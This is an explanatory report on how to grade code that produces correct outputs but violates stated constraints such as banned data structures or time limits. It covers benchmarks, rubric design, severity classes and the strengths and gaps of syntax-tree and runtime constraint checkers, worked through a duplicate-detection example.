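# Grading code that works but breaks the task's stated constraints

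## Working code, stated constraints and who grades them

Most programming tasks specify what a program must output for each input. Many also set constraints on how the program is written or run, such as using no hash table or outside library, staying under a time limit, or including a comment on every function. Some programs produce the right outputs but break one of these constraints. Teachers see them in coursework, software teams see them when reviewing changes to a shared project, and researchers see them in benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks used to compare language models (AI systems that write text and code on request). Graders differ in how they treat such programs, and many automatic graders check only the outputs.

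### One task, four answers

A small example is the task of reporting, in Python, whether a list of integers contains a duplicate. The code must run in O(n log n) time without using a set or a dictionary, but it may call Python's built-in sorting. Python's sets and dictionaries are hash tables, which compute where to store each item from the item itself, so finding an item takes about as long among a million as among ten.

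Answer A sorts the list, which brings equal numbers together, and compares neighbours.

```python
def has_duplicate(nums):
    s = sorted(nums)
    for i in range(len(s) - 1):
        if s[i] == s[i + 1]:
            return True
    return False
```

Answer B puts the numbers into a set, which keeps one copy of each, and checks whether anything disappeared.

```python
def has_duplicate(nums):
    return len(set(nums)) < len(nums)
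```

Answer C compares every number with every later one.

```python
def has_duplicate(nums):
    for i in range(len(nums)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(nums)):
            if nums[i] == nums[j]:
                return True
    return False
```

Answer D is the same as answer A, except that its loop stops one step early and skips the last pair, so it wrongly returns False on [1, 2, 2].

```python
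def has_duplicate(nums):
    s = sorted(nums)
    for i in range(len(s) - 2):
        if s[i] == s[i + 1]:
            return True
    return False
```

The time limit uses O-notation, which describes how a program's work grows with n, the size of its input. Black (2008), in *big-O notation*, an entry in an algorithms dictionary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines f(n) = O(g(n)) to mean that there are positive constants c and k such that 0 ≤ f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for every n ≥ k. Constant factors and small inputs therefore don't affect whether a bound holds. When a list has no duplicates, C makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons. This is at most n²/2, so C takes O(n²) time. It does not take O(n log n) time, because the ratio of its comparisons to n log n grows without limit. A's sort takes O(n log n) time, and its pass over the neighbours adds only n − 1 comparisons.

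Log n is roughly the number of times one can halve n before reaching 1, which is about 20 for a million. So on a million different numbers, A needs something like 20 million steps. C needs about 500 billion, which takes nearly three hours at 50 million comparisons a second. On a list of ten numbers, C makes 45 comparisons, too few for anyone to notice the difference in speed.

The notation sets only an upper limit. B takes time proportional to n on average, and anything that is O(n) is also O(n log n), so B is within the limit. Some inputs can make a hash table much slower, but this example judges it by its average, as programmers usually do. Black remarks that people often misuse the notation as though it meant "equal to", and a grader who did that would mark B down for being faster than the task requires.

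| Answer | Right outputs | No set or dictionary | O(n log n) time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | yes |
| C | yes | yes | no |
| D | no | yes | yes |

### What "it works" means

A program is functionally correct if it gives the required output on every allowed input. A, B and C do this, but D does not. Nobody can run a program on every list of integers, so graders rely on unit tests, which are small automatic checks that each run the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. A program that passes all its tests counts as functionally correct.

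Testing the code that language models write replaced an older way of grading it, which compared the text of an answer with the text of a reference solution. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, objected that such matching cannot account for the huge number of different programs that do the same job, which may share hardly a line. In their data, wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a measure of textual overlap. They also argued that developers themselves judge code by tests, and that a project will usually accept new code only once it passes some.

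Their benchmark, HumanEval, has 164 hand-written problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. To score a model on it they generated n answers per problem (200 in their experiments), counted the c answers that passed every test, and estimated the chance that at least one of k answers would pass:

pass@k = the average over problems of 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. With k = 1, the expression simplifies to c/n, the fraction of answers that pass. This gives pass@1, the figure most leaderboards report, which is the share of tasks on which a model's first answer passes all the tests. Codex, the OpenAI model the paper introduced, scored 28.8%.

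The measure is still in use. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) gave 15 models five attempts each at 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a numerical method for engineering problems. Function correctness, which the paper calls "equivalent to empirical Pass@1", ranged from 32.9% for the weakest model to 87.1% for Claude Fable 5.1.

A pass rate is only as reliable as the tests behind it. *Benchmarks and Metrics for Evaluations of Code Generation* (2024) defines a program as correct "with respect to" a given set of test cases if it is right on all of them. If the tests for the duplicate task are the empty list, [1, 2, 3], [4, 4, 7] and [5, 5, 5], D passes all four. It fails only when the largest number occurs exactly twice and no other number repeats, and someone writing tests in a hurry could easily leave that case out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy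 of Computer Science* cites Edsger Dijkstra's dictum that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and explains that this is because a tester can try only finitely many inputs, for a finite time.

Current benchmarks have this problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the benchmark SWE-Bench Pro and estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests with such low coverage that an incomplete fix can pass. Others have tests that reject working code because they require implementation details the prompt never mentioned. If a hidden test for the duplicate task called a helper function by a particular name, for example, A would fail for not using a name it was never given.

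### Correct relative to what?

We can't say whether B is correct until someone sets the standard. Gotshalks (2009) illustrates this in *Design by Contract*, a set of course slides, with a one-line program that prints "Hello world". The program alone is neither correct nor incorrect, because correctness is a relation between a program and its specification, the statement of what the program has to satisfy. The philosopher Raymond Turner, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, calls this the specification's "correctness jurisdiction" over the thing built.

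The duplicate task specifies the output, bans sets and dictionaries, and sets a time limit. B produces the correct output but doesn't meet all three requirements. So when someone reports that B "works", this usually means that B meets the requirements the tests cover, and tests generally cover only outputs.

B should have a different label from D, because B gives the right answer every time, while D occasionally gives a wrong one without warning. There is some justification for calling B incorrect too, since the task's author did ask for all three things. But if one grade covered both, readers couldn't tell from it whether the code reliably gives right answers, which most people would want to know first.

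It is better to judge separately whether code gives the right outputs and whether it complies with the task's stated constraints. A constraint is a requirement stated in the task about how the programmer must write, build or run the answer, beyond the outputs it must give. Code complies if it satisfies these constraints. D complies, although its outputs are wrong. Tang (2026), in *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation*, frames the two judgments as "does it work?" and "does it follow the rules?", and finds that existing benchmarks concentrate on the first.

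*CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025), a benchmark of 1,000 Python tasks with about seven constraints each, uses a broader definition of a constraint than this report does. It counts any explicit requirement on how code should be written "or behave". One of its examples, a ban on built-in sorting functions, is also a constraint under the narrower definition. Two others are rounding the final output to two decimal places and leaving out any combination that contains the number 7. An ordinary unit test can check both of those, so this report treats them as part of functional correctness. A compliance rate from CIFE therefore partly measures whether the outputs are right, which matters when comparing it with other figures.

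### Four kinds of constraint

Many constraints forbid or require particular constructs, such as a library, a data structure or a type of loop. A ban on sets and dictionaries is one example. *SWE-IF* (Zhong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a function that must use a for loop to return the n-th Fibonacci number. A recursive version, which calls itself on smaller numbers, passes the tests but breaks the instruction.

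In *Benchmarking Language Model Creativity*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) generate many such bans to push models toward less common solutions. They have GPT-4 solve a programming-contest problem and list the techniques in its solution, such as for loops, recursion and hash maps. They then ban one of these at random and have it solve the problem again, repeating this up to five times. Companies have more ordinary reasons for their constraints. Tang gives the example of a developer who must style a web page with CSS Modules instead of the rival tool Tailwind, and must build drag-and-drop from the browser's own features instead of the usual library.

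Limits on time and memory apply to what happens when the code runs. The O(n log n) ceiling, for example, is meant to rule out programs like C. *BigO(Bench)* (Chambon, Roziere and colleagues, 2025) opens with the same situation, in which a junior developer's program passes every test but fails in production because its algorithm is O(n²) and the real data run to millions of records. If the duplicate task had allowed only a fixed amount of extra memory, A would have broken that limit, because `sorted` makes a second copy of the list.

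Style and documentation constraints are for the people who read the code. Zhong and colleagues' set of 30 checkable instructions includes a maximum line length and a prescribed format for docstrings, the short descriptions that Python programmers attach to functions. Gunnu and colleagues have a constraint that calls for a comment on the purpose and logic of each function. A, as printed above, would fail this constraint because it has no comments.

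Finally, some rules govern how the programmer does the work, such as not editing the tests, not touching other files, and not copying from a classmate. Unlike the other constraints, these can be broken without leaving a trace in the finished program. For example, if a project contains D and a failing test for [1, 2, 2], a programmer asked to fix D could delete the test instead, and every remaining test would pass. To catch this, a grader needs the record of changes as well as the code.

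These kinds of constraint overlap. For example, a cap on the number of branches in a function is partly a style rule and partly a limit on constructs. The classification mainly determines whether a grader must examine the source text, the running program, or the history of the work.

### The graders and what they want a grade for

A suite of unit tests gives A, B and C the same mark, and rejects D if it includes a case where D fails. It can also reject C if it uses a very long list and a time limit, but comparing outputs cannot reveal what is wrong with B.

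A static check, which automatically inspects source code without running it, has roughly the opposite strengths. A search for the word `set` finds B's violation immediately, but D's mistake, a 2 where there should be a 1, breaks no rule that a static check would normally include. The static checks programmers know best are linters, which scan code for breaches of a rulebook, and Zhong and colleagues build most of their compliance checks on them. Tang notes that software teams enforce their own constraints through linters, automatic build checks and code review.

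A model judge is a language model asked to grade an answer. It can check constraints that are hard to put into a rule, such as whether a comment explains a function clearly. Gunnu and colleagues use GPT-4o-mini to decide whether an answer satisfies each constraint and to label the answer completely correct, partly correct or incorrect. They chose a model because, they say, hand-written tests do not work for open-ended tasks. The drawback is that the model judges correctness by reading the code rather than running it, and D is a program that reads very well. Lu and colleagues use tests to decide whether the program is correct, and GPT-4 to list the techniques in it for comparison with the banned ones.

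Teachers grade to certify learning. A teacher who bans sets from the duplicate task probably wants to see whether the student can find duplicates by sorting. However well B runs, it doesn't show whether the student can do that. This gives the teacher a reason to take the breach seriously that a user of the program would not have.

Developers grade code when they accept or reject a change, or pick one of two suggested snippets. A developer with no stake in the ban might well prefer B, which is a single line and faster. But developers also reject a good deal of code that passes its tests. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR had four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a shared project, review 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. METR estimates that they would have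 rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's automatic grader, even after allowing for noise in their decisions. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the problem at all. The models dated from 2024 and 2025, had one attempt each and could not respond to comments. Much of what the maintainers objected to was never a written constraint of the task, so the result bears on the gap between passing tests and being acceptable, and only indirectly on broken instructions.

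Others use grades indirectly. For researchers measuring a model's ability, it matters whether the score reflects solving problems or solving them as instructed. A company choosing a coding tool may care most about whether the tool will follow its ban on a certain library. Model developers use grades for training. Zhong and colleagues point out that pass@k remains a dominant reward signal in training where a model attempts tasks and an automatic check decides which attempts to reinforce. With such a reward, B earns the same as A, so the training doesn't favor following the ban. C also earns the same if the test lists are short, as does D if the tests omit [1, 2, 2].

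## Turning the task's wording into rubric items

Judging compliance requires turning the task's sentences into questions that two graders would answer the same way. Teachers and benchmark designers write these questions as a rubric, a grading scheme in which each item is a separate criterion. Several recent benchmarks for coding agents (AI systems that carry out software tasks on their own) use rubrics because open-ended tasks have many valid solutions and no single test suite can check them all. *sudo L7* (2026) has 1,287 items for 60 such tasks, with a median of 22 per task. The duplicate-finding task needs only three items, but its author left a lot unspecified.

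### Finding the constraints and splitting them

The rubric's writer starts by collecting every requirement in the material the programmer received, including any starter code. In a long exchange with an AI assistant, this material also includes the later messages, where the developer may add constraints or withdraw earlier ones. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), which builds tasks from such exchanges, keeps only the requirements still in force at the end. Each must come from the developer's own instructions or from a proposal by the agent that the developer explicitly approved, so none can be inferred from the finished code.

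That last restriction also matters for the duplicate task. Someone using answer A as the model solution could easily write the item "sorts the list", but the task allows sorting but doesn't require it. A programmer could also comply by inserting the numbers one by one into a balanced search tree, which keeps them in order and also takes O(n log n) time. *RubricArmor* (2026), a method for generating rubrics with a language model, instructs the model not to "add unsupported obligations or exclude alternative correct answers".

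The duplicate task sets a required output, a time limit, and a ban on sets and dictionaries, and it allows the built-in sort. That permission doesn't need a rubric item because nobody can break it. The Python requirement doesn't need one either, because the tests can't run an answer in another language.

The time limit and the ban are in the same sentence of the task, so a careless writer might copy them into one rubric item, "runs in O(n log n) time without a set or dictionary". A single yes-or-no mark can't show that B is fast enough but uses a set. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (2026) gives a rule of thumb that most items joined by "and" should be split. *CodeIF* (Yan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) does this on a large scale, with an average of 12.9 yes-or-no instructions for each of 1,200 programming tasks.

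Splitting a constraint into too many items can distort the score. If a grader made the ban on sets and the ban on dictionaries separate items, B would satisfy two constraints out of three instead of one out of two, and its compliance would rise from 50% to 67% with no change in the code. One item is better because sets and dictionaries are both hash tables, and the task's author presumably had one reason for banning them. Adding an overlapping item, such as "finds duplicates without hashing", would instead penalize B twice for using one set. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) warns rubric writers against punishing one error more than once.

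A grader should also be able to judge each item alone. *Rubricon* (2026) requires an explicit pass condition for every item and forbids items that depend on another item's verdict. "Meets the time limit by an allowed method" would break this rule. Some constraints do depend on others. For example, a rule about a function's parameters assumes that the function exists. Yan and colleagues keep both items in such pairs and record which one depends on the other.

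### Mandatory or preferred, and on what evidence

Words like "must" and "without" mark a constraint as mandatory, while "ideally" and "if possible" mark a preference. MISRA, a collaboration of car manufacturers, suppliers and engineering consultancies, has a more formal version of this distinction in its guidelines for safety-related C and C++ programs. *MISRA Compliance:2020* (MISRA, 2020) distinguishes mandatory guidelines, which nobody may break, from required ones, which a programmer may break only with a documented and authorised exception called a deviation. Programmers should follow a third kind, advisory guidelines, as far as is reasonably practical. A project may promote a required guideline to mandatory but may not demote it to advisory.

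Graders could use a similar safeguard, because they are tempted to reread a "must" as a preference when an answer they like has broken it. Both constraints in the duplicate task are mandatory. If the task's author had written "ideally without a set", B would comply but miss a preference.

The rubric should then name the evidence that settles each item. MISRA requires a plan that lists the compiler, analysis tool or manual procedure used to check each guideline, along with proof that the tool can detect violations. *Trace2Eval* (2026) also specifies evidence requirements for the items in its rubric for coding agents. In the duplicate task, graders use unit tests to determine whether the outputs are right, the source code to determine whether the answer uses a set or dictionary, and an analysis of the algorithm to determine whether it meets the time limit. Timings on long lists can support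 that analysis, but two graders with different computers will get different timings, so the rubric has to specify which evidence takes precedence if they disagree.

Small changes in wording can make an item much harder to check. MISRA calls a rule decidable if a tool can always determine whether code follows it, and notes that a rule is probably undecidable if it depends on what happens at run time, such as whether the program ever reaches a particular line. "The source contains no expression that makes a set" is therefore a safer item than "the program never makes a set".

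### Letter and purpose

The College Board, which runs the Advanced Placement exams for American high school students, settles many borderline cases before grading starts. Most of the one-point items on its Java exam come with rules for when an answer "can still earn" the point and when it will not. In College Board's *AP Computer Science A 2024 Scoring Guidelines* (2024), one question requires students to return an ArrayList, Java's resizable list. A student who never declares one loses the point for creating it but can still earn a separate point for adding a string to the list, so the missing construct is penalized only once. *sudo L7* similarly attaches a note to nearly every item telling the grader how to apply it.

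Most borderline cases arise because the letter of a constraint conflicts with its purpose. *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) describes experiments on this with a rule against wearing shoes indoors. Someone in brand-new shoes breaks the letter but not the purpose, and someone with very dirty bare feet does the reverse. People weigh both when deciding whether someone broke the rule, so two conscientious graders can easily disagree.

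Model judges have the same difficulty. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), five models applied 56 general principles for AI behaviour to a range of scenarios. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the scenarios. One of these was about desiring only "humanity's benefit". A ban on sets is far less vague, so coding constraints should cause less trouble.

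A grader can sensibly follow the task's wording where it is clear and the author's stated purpose where it is not. If the author stated no purpose, an answer that satisfies any reasonable reading should get the credit, because the programmer had only the wording to go on, and the author should reword the task. This lets some people exploit loopholes on purpose, but the author can close a loophole for next time, whereas a student who has lost marks over an unannounced reading can do nothing about it.

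### Five hard cases

Suppose someone answers the duplicate task by building a hash table out of ordinary lists.

```python
def has_duplicate(nums):
    size = 2 * len(nums) + 1
    buckets = [[] for _ in range(size)]
    for x in nums:
        bucket = buckets[x % size]
        if x in bucket:
            return True
        bucket.append(x)
    return False
```

The task bans sets and dictionaries, and this code contains neither. It defeats the purpose if the teacher wanted to see sorting, but more than meets it if the teacher wanted students to stop relying on ready-made hash tables, because the code builds its own. This is also a natural way to write the code on a platform without sets. Since the ban's wording is clear, the answer should pass, though it would fail a ban on "hash tables". If the wording could be read either way, as in "no built-in shortcuts", and the task's author gives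 no purpose, the grader should also let the answer pass.

A library call can hide the hash table. NumPy, a numerical library for Python, has a function that returns the distinct values in a list, so `len(np.unique(nums)) < len(nums)` solves the task in one line. The function used to sort the values, but NumPy (2025) announced in the release notes for version 2.3.0 that it now tries to use a hash table for certain data types. Upgrading NumPy could therefore make the same answer start using a hash table.

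The NumPy answer passes under the task's actual wording because the programmer used no Python set or dictionary. If the task had banned "hash tables", it would be unclear whether the ban covered the library's internals. For a teacher, it hardly matters whether NumPy sorts or hashes, because the student does neither, and the teacher needs a constraint on library calls. If the ban exists for security reasons, the internals do matter, and the grader should check the version in use. Otherwise, the grader should judge the code the programmer wrote. Code that uses `Counter` from Python's standard library would still fail, because `Counter` is a type of dictionary.

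If someone adds the line `seen = set()` to answer A and never touches `seen` again, it is debatable whether that counts as "using" a set, but it almost never defeats the purpose of the ban. College Board's *AP Computer Science A Course and Exam Description* (2025) lists extra code with no side effect among the errors that graders ignore. A grader should ignore the unused set too, perhaps with a comment about clutter. However, the line would crash the program on a platform that has no sets. An unused import can also do harm where a security rule bans a library, because importing a library in Python runs code from it.

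A time limit in O-notation is ambiguous unless the author says whether it applies to expected or worst-case time. Suppose the task allowed sets and required O(n) time. B takes O(n) expected time but O(n²) in the worst case, when the numbers keep landing in the same part of the hash table. The task's purpose usually shows which one the author means. No method that works only by comparing numbers can find duplicates in O(n) time in the worst case, so an author who allows sets and writes "O(n)" almost certainly means expected time. An author writing for a public web service may mean the worst case, since an attacker could choose numbers that collide. If nothing in the task points either way, the grader should accept expected time for hash tables. The same rule is needed for the hand-built table above, even under the original O(n log n) limit, because a list of different multiples of `size` would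 all land in one bucket and the program would make as many comparisons as C.

Programmers usually take "no extra memory" to mean a fixed amount that doesn't grow with the list, since even a loop counter needs some memory. Answer A's `sorted` exceeds that limit. `nums.sort()` reorders the original list, but Python may still use temporary space for up to half of the elements. A hand-written heapsort would meet the limit by rearranging the list in place, and it runs in O(n log n) time.

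But if the task also permits the built-in sort, using it means accepting the memory it allocates. The specific permission should outweigh the general ban on extra memory, so `nums.sort()` passes. The case for `sorted` is weaker because it keeps a full copy that the programmer could have avoided, and the ban was presumably meant to save memory. The permission still covers `sorted`, so a grader given that wording should accept both. A task author writing for a small device should state the limit in bytes or require the programmer to write the sort.

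### How serious is the breach?

Knowing why a constraint exists also helps a grader decide how much a breach matters. *A Rationale-Based Classification of MISRA C Guidelines* (Bagnara, Bagnara and Hill, 2021) sorts MISRA's 175 guidelines for C into 16 groups according to the reason for each. The two largest groups cover misuse of the language, its tools or its libraries (41 guidelines) and mistakes that programmers make by misreading or mistyping code (38). The paper argues that knowing the reason for a guideline prevents misunderstandings and helps a team decide whether to comply with it or deviate from it.

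How many points B should lose for using a set depends on the reason for the ban. In an exercise on sorting, the breach is about as serious as it can be, because B never sorts. If the target platform has no sets, B won't run there, so it would already fail tests on that platform, and the grader should not count the same failure twice.

Graders can easily underrate security rules, because code that breaks them can pass every ordinary test. Bagnara and colleagues describe a C program that usually sets a variable before using it. On the rare path where it does not, an attacker who controls the leftover contents of memory can make the program call any function the attacker has placed there. Graders should judge the severity of such a breach by its worst plausible outcome, even if the tests hardly ever reach it.

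House style is at the other end. MISRA leaves layout, naming and the use of comments to each organisation's own style guide, because they are subjective and don't directly affect whether the code is correct. If the ban on sets were only a team's taste, B's breach would be slight. The team could still refuse the code until its author changed it, because a constraint can be mandatory even if breaking it does little harm.

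Some rubrics use a single scale for whether a requirement is mandatory and how much damage breaking it does. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) gives a weight of 5 to essential items, without which an answer is invalid, 3 or 4 to important items, and 1 or 2 to optional ones. The scale is simple, but it can't represent a house rule that everybody must follow but that does little damage when broken. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* ties its quality scores to consequences, with 0 for a defect that would block the change, 1 for acceptable code and 2 for clearly good work. Graders can apply levels described this way more easily than a bare "major" or "minor".

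Graders should give little weight to excuses included in an answer. MISRA does not allow deviations for the programmer's convenience, or where a reasonable alternative would have avoided the breach. B could have sorted the list, so a comment explaining that a set was simpler would not make its breach less serious.

### The finished rubric

The rubric below assumes that the duplicate task is a course exercise on sorting. A breach is high severity if the answer no longer serves the item's purpose, and low severity if it mostly still does. All three items are mandatory.

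| Question | Evidence | Rulings made beforehand | Severity of a "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the function give the right answer for every list of integers? | Unit tests, including an empty list, [1, 2, 2] and a list without repeats | Reordering the caller's list is allowed | High |
| Does the code do without sets and dictionaries? | Source code | `frozenset`, `Counter` and set comprehensions count as sets or dictionaries; hand-built hash tables and the insides of other library functions do not; ignore a set that the code never uses | High if the set or dictionary finds the duplicates; low if it does a side job |
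| Does the code run in O(n log n) time? | Analysis of the algorithm, with timings on long lists as support | Use expected time for hash tables and worst-case time for everything else; faster is fine | High for O(n²) or worse; low for a slight excess, such as O(n log² n) |

A rubric is worth testing on known answers before using it. Here A should pass every item, and B, C and D should each fail exactly one. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* similarly scores each task's reference solution under the full protocol before admitting the task.

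Another useful test case is a function that always returns False. It uses no set and runs almost instantly, so it meets both constraints. *Rubricon* removes items that evasive or weak answers can satisfy, but a grader can't drop a ban for that reason, since an empty file satisfies any ban. Compliance scores should therefore appear next to the verdict on correctness.

### What the task never stated

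All of this concerns constraints that the author wrote down. Developers also have expectations they never mention, and a recent study tried to measure how often generated code disappoints them. Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, took 49 problems from HumanEval+, a version of the HumanEval benchmark with more tests. They removed some of the requirements from each problem and turned what they had removed into hidden tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1, both well behind today's leading models, then wrote five answers to each shortened problem. For each problem the authors calculated

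intent violation rate = answers that pass the stated test but fail a hidden one / answers that pass the stated test

and averaged the result over the problems where at least one answer passed the stated test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the stated tests 94.3% of the time and had a violation rate of 54.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 40.4% to 68.1%. GPT-4.1 passed 92.7% and had a rate of 63.5%, with an interval of 50.0% to 76.5%. With so few problems, the study can't tell which model did better.

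The rates depended on which requirement the authors had removed, and hardly on chance. On 25 of the 47 problems that counted for Claude, every answer that passed the stated test failed a hidden one, and on another 20 none of them failed. One original problem asked for the "sorted unique elements" of a list. Without the word "sorted", no answer from either model passed the hidden test for ascending order. When the authors removed a similar requirement from a problem about prime factors, every answer still met it, because the usual method produces the factors in ascending order.

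Some of these failures are hard to call violations of intent. Another problem originally required ascending order if the sum of the first and last numbers was odd and descending order if it was even. The models received only a request for a sorted copy of the list, and they sorted it. In a third problem they had to swap upper and lower case, but the hidden test also required them to reverse any string that contained no letters, which no programmer could have guessed. The study shows that models rarely recover deleted details that were arbitrary, but it is much weaker evidence of how often they miss what a developer could reasonably expect.

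Haing and colleagues acknowledge part of this, noting that one person's judgment defined the intent behind each problem and presenting the rate as a relative diagnostic. The hidden requirements in their examples concern outputs, so this report counts them under functional correctness rather than compliance. Their quality checks found that 11 of the 49 problems initially had faults, including stated tests that no answer could pass without meeting a hidden requirement. OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro found the same kind of fault in a published benchmark.

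If an answer loses credit for something the task never mentioned, the grade arguably measures luck in guessing. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks and found that models often guess the ones a prompt leaves out, though inconsistently. Task writers could state every requirement, but in the same study, putting all of them into one prompt made performance worse because the models struggled with long and complex instructions.

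Good programmers are also supposed to notice things without being told. In 55 of the 60 tasks in *sudo L7*, an agent whose code works can still fail on judgment alone, under a rubric it never sees. Failing the agent is fair if it could have found the expectation in the project's files, or if the expectation is an ordinary professional duty, such as not deleting a user's data. It would be unfair to fail an agent for breaking the rule about strings without letters. Even a fair deduction belongs under a separate heading for quality, because a compliance score should measure how well an answer followed the instructions the agent received.

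A published general rule is often the best way to handle a flaw that the task doesn't forbid. Sorting the caller's list in place can cause trouble elsewhere in a program, and many teachers would dislike it, but the duplicate task doesn't rule it out. The College Board's 2025 guidelines withhold certain points from any answer that modifies the data it receives, whatever the question. Under that rule, an answer using `nums.sort()` could fairly lose a point. Without such a rule, the teacher can write a comment in the margin and add the rule before the next class.

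## Checking which constructs the code uses

The question about sets and dictionaries looks like the easiest of the three in the duplicate task's rubric to automate. A grader can search the program's text, run a linter, inspect the syntax tree, or run the code with sets and dictionaries disabled. Each method is wrong in different cases. None of them can check whether a comment is clear or a design is sensible, so graders often use a model judge for constraints like these.

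### Text search and linters

A search for the letters `set` catches B, but it would also flag a variable named `offset` or the comment "no set needed".

*Steerable Instruction Following Coding Data Synthesis with Actor-Parametric Schema Co-Evolution* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents IFCodeBench, a benchmark of 530 Python problems with instructions about which constructs to use. Its sample tasks show how easily text search fails. One bans Python's built-in `max` but requires a function named `max_aggregate`, so a search for `max` would reject every possible answer. A whole-word search avoids that error but fails on another task, which bans `for` loops and requires a list comprehension (Python's shorthand for building a list), because list comprehensions also contain the word `for`.

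Text search works better when a banned construct has only one usual spelling. *ProjDevBench* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 20 programming projects, mostly in C++, and used scripts to search the files for banned text such as `using namespace std`. In five projects, the agent has to write its own version of a standard C++ container, such as a list or a map, and the script rejects any library header that isn't on a list of permitted ones. This is safer than listing banned headers, because the task's author doesn't have to think of every way to get a ready-made container. However, the script can still miss an unlisted header if a permitted header includes it.

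Linters usually check the parsed program rather than its raw text, so comments and similar names don't cause false matches. Pylint, a linter for Python, has an optional rule that flags calls to any built-in function on a list the team supplies. With `set` on the list, the rule would catch B. It would miss `{x for x in nums}`, which builds a set without calling a function.

A linter with a suitable rule can be more reliable than a busy person. *Human vs. Automated Coding Style Grading in Computing Education* (Perretta, Weimer and DeOrio, 2019) compared linter warnings with the marks that hired student graders gave to 621 C++ submissions. More warnings should have meant lower marks, but the correlation was only −0.22 for line length and −0.21 for deep nesting, where −1 would be a perfect match. The marking scale had three steps and most submissions got full marks, which would weaken any correlation.

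Some individual grades are harder to excuse. The rubric set a soft limit of 80 characters per line, but about 27% of the submissions with full marks for line length had ten or more lines over 90 characters, and about 23% of those with no marks for it had no lines that long. One student got full marks for using helper functions despite having 746 lines of duplicated code.

The same study describes variable naming as a criterion that linters handle badly. A rule against names shorter than three characters would flag `i` as a loop counter, which programmers accept, but would pass a student's function whose inputs were named `arg1` to `arg8`.

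### Inspecting the syntax tree

Before running a program, Python parses it into an abstract syntax tree. Each node of the tree is one construct, such as a loop, a function call or a name, and its branches are the parts of that construct. The tree leaves out comments and spacing. In B's tree, the comparison `<` has two branches, both calls to `len`. The left-hand call contains a call to `set`.

Python's standard `ast` module gives programmers access to this tree, so a check for the duplicate task is short.

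```python
import ast

BRACES = (ast.Set, ast.SetComp, ast.Dict, ast.DictComp)
NAMES = ("set", "frozenset", "dict", "Counter", "defaultdict")

def find_banned(source):
    found = []
    for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(source)):
        if isinstance(node, BRACES):
            found.append(node.lineno)
        elif isinstance(node, ast.Call) and isinstance(node.func, ast.Name):
            if node.func.id in NAMES:
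                found.append(node.lineno)
    return found
```

The check visits every node. It records the line number of any set or dictionary written in braces, and of any call to a function whose name is on the list. None of the four answers contains braces, so only the calls matter.

| Answer | Function calls in the tree | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A | `sorted`, `range`, `len` | `[]` |
| B | `len`, `set`, `len` | `[2]` |
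| C | `range`, `len`, `range`, `len` | `[]` |
| D | `sorted`, `range`, `len` | `[]` |

The check flags B on its second line and passes the rest, which is the right result for this rubric item.

The check can easily produce a false alarm. If someone adds the line `seen = set()` to answer A and never uses the set, the check flags it, even though an unused set doesn't count under the rubric. To avoid this, the check would also have to test whether any later code reads `seen`.

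A miss takes only one extra line.

```python
make = set

def has_duplicate(nums):
    return len(make(nums)) < len(nums)
```

This is answer B with another name for the constructor. The tree contains calls to `len` and `make`, and neither is on the list, so the check returns `[]`. Few people would write this by accident, but an honest programmer could easily write `len(dict.fromkeys(nums)) < len(nums)`, which uses a common Python idiom for removing repeats. The check misses that too, because it covers only calls to plain names and `fromkeys` is a method of `dict`.

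A grader could widen the check to flag every appearance of the names `set` and `dict`. This catches both answers, but it also flags `isinstance(nums, set)`, which only tests whether the input is a set.

Even the wider check can't see inside a library.

```python
from statistics import multimode

def has_duplicate(nums):
    return len(multimode(nums)) < len(nums)
```

The function `multimode` returns the most common values in a list. If no number repeats, every number is equally common and the function returns them all. Otherwise it returns fewer, so the answer is correct. Python implements `multimode` with a `Counter`, which is a dictionary. The duplicate task's rubric doesn't count the insides of library functions, so the check is right to pass this answer. If the task banned all hash tables, the check would be wrong to pass it, and the grader would also need a list of permitted imports.

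Published checkers have similar gaps. Huang and colleagues wrote IFCodeBench's instructions from templates, starting with a library of 27. Each of these has its own syntax-tree check, and they print two of the checks. The first looks for a variable with a given name but collects names only from simple assignments. One of their sample tasks forbids a variable named `index`, and this check would miss it in both `for index in range(10)` and `index, total = 0, 0`. The second counts `if` statements. Python's syntax tree stores an `elif` as a second `if` inside the first, so a single `if`/`elif`/`else` chain counts as two and fails an instruction to include exactly one.

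Huang and colleagues guard against false alarms. Each time they add an instruction to a problem, a model must produce a solution that passes the unit tests and every check so far, which rules out a check that rejects everything. The procedure is much weaker against misses, because it doesn't require an answer that each check must reject. Anyone writing a check for the duplicate task should therefore try it on B and the `dict.fromkeys` answer as well as on A.

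### Running the code with the construct blocked or logged

A grader can also check what the code does at run time. Python looks up names as the code runs, so the grader can replace the built-in constructors with a function that raises an error.

```python
def blocked(*args):
    raise RuntimeError("banned constructor")

env = {"set": blocked, "frozenset": blocked, "dict": blocked}
exec(source, env)
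env["has_duplicate"]([3, 1, 3])
```

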